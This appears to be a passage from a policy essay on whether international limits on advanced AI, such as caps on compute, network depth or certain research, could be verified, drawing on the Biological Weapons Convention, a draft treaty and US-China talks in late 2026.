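The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons and is still in force, with nearly 190 member countries. It has no inspectors, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. The Soviet Union helped write the convention, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. Negotiations on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft.

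The ban on biological weapons has lasted partly because most armies don't want them. They act slowly and may infect the side that uses them, and the United States had given up its own before the convention existed. Most countries therefore give up very little by complying. A ban on deliberation would be as hard to check but would take away something every government and company wants.

### What inspectors could see in AI

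Large training runs, like battleships, are hard to hide. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, in 100 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs about 29,000 chips and roughly 40 megawatts, as much electricity as 30,000 American homes use. Satellites can spot the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment.

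**Chip counting** starts at the few factories that make advanced chips. Inspectors would register each chip, then visit data centres to check that it was still there. The count would have to include chips already in use, and many are missing. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security, put the number smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were as fast as the ones in the example, they could do nearly five such runs at once. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so a chip's location doesn't show who is using it.

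**Data-centre inspection** can show what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Much of the equipment still needs development. A monitor could distinguish training from ordinary use by the traffic between chips, but the traffic from a model that runs 60 layers twice would look much like that from a model with 120 layers.

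**Training records** reveal more. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the parameters they are working on. The developer would later hand over its code, data and saved parameters, and an inspector would repeat a short stretch of the training to see whether the fingerprints match. The inspector could check a random sample of chips. If a developer hides a run on 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 1,000.

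**Interviews and whistleblowers** can reveal things that machines don't record. Building a frontier model takes hundreds of staff, and some of them would know if it used latent reasoning. But staff can't report a learned search they don't know about.

| Method | Large training run | Network deeper than a cap | Network that has learned to plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and chip counting | Yes, if few chips are missing | No | No |
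| Monitoring in data centres | Yes | Only with access to the code | No |
| Repeating parts of the training | Yes, if the records are complete | Yes | Shows the training methods, not what the network learned |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Probably | Yes, if someone talks | Only if the staff know |

The methods that could expose a forbidden design also reveal the most secrets. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an outside agency could carry out the inspections and report only whether a country had complied, but both countries would have to trust the agency.

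### A draft treaty that restricts research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, published a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

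At the speed assumed above, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would take about five years to reach the upper limit and 18 days to reach the lower one. That pace makes it hard to build a frontier model in secret. It wouldn't stop someone from restoring a restricted model, because in the s1 experiment a model learned to reason after 26 minutes of training on 16 chips.

The draft would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous models within the limits. It would prohibit work that makes frontier AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work that would make the treaty harder to verify, such as methods for spreading a training run across many small sites. Inspectors would enforce this partly by tracking and interviewing researchers.

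A treaty could use the same approach to forbid research on latent reasoning or reinforcement learning on long tasks. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on whatever a network learns, but much harder than a limit on large data centres, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips, and permitted research on reliability might look almost identical to the forbidden work. The draft itself acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that new methods could make it less effective.

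### Diplomacy in late 2026

American and Chinese leaders are discussing much smaller steps. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The two governments then set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts saw value in the working groups.

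In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. Compliance would be hard to check, since a weapon that waits for a human's approval may look the same as one that doesn't.

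Xi sounds more willing to cooperate than Trump (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026), but Xi hasn't publicly offered to accept a particular limit on Chinese models. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

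Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, says in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". This could change, since uncertainty caused by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026).

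The United Nations is also moving slowly. On November 23, Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His term ends this month, so his successor would have to pursue it.

Governments in Geneva have agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, which may not be binding. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about 100 times as long by the end of that period. A treaty that set a fixed limit on AI performance could be badly out of date before states signed it.

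### What a Western restriction could achieve alone

A restriction that China did not join would have a limited effect on which models people can get. Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download for free, are about four months behind the best closed models. If every Western government imposed a ban on deliberation that set its developers back 17 months, Western models would be about 13 months behind the Chinese ones. At the current pace, the world would get unrestricted models of any given ability only about four months later than without the ban.

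The four-month gap also means that Western customers would lose about four months of progress instead of 17 if they could use Chinese models. Western developers would have no such protection and might lose most of their valuable business. If the law also forbade customers to use unrestricted models, Western businesses would lose the full 17 months while their foreign competitors didn't.

The gap could widen, because Chinese developers would have fewer new Western models to learn from and Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. But even if the gap tripled to a year, the restricted models would still be five months behind the Chinese ones. When Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic in September, he warned, according to ABC News, that Chinese companies could eventually pull ahead and create a "significant national security risk".

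A Western cap on opaque serial depth would be much easier to sustain, at least until a Chinese developer used loops or latent reasoning to build a clearly better model. To prevent that, China would have to join, and it would care exactly how depth was counted. The two models that Redwood Research found awkward to classify, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3, are both Chinese, and the Chinese government would be unlikely to accept a formula that made them look more dangerous than they are.
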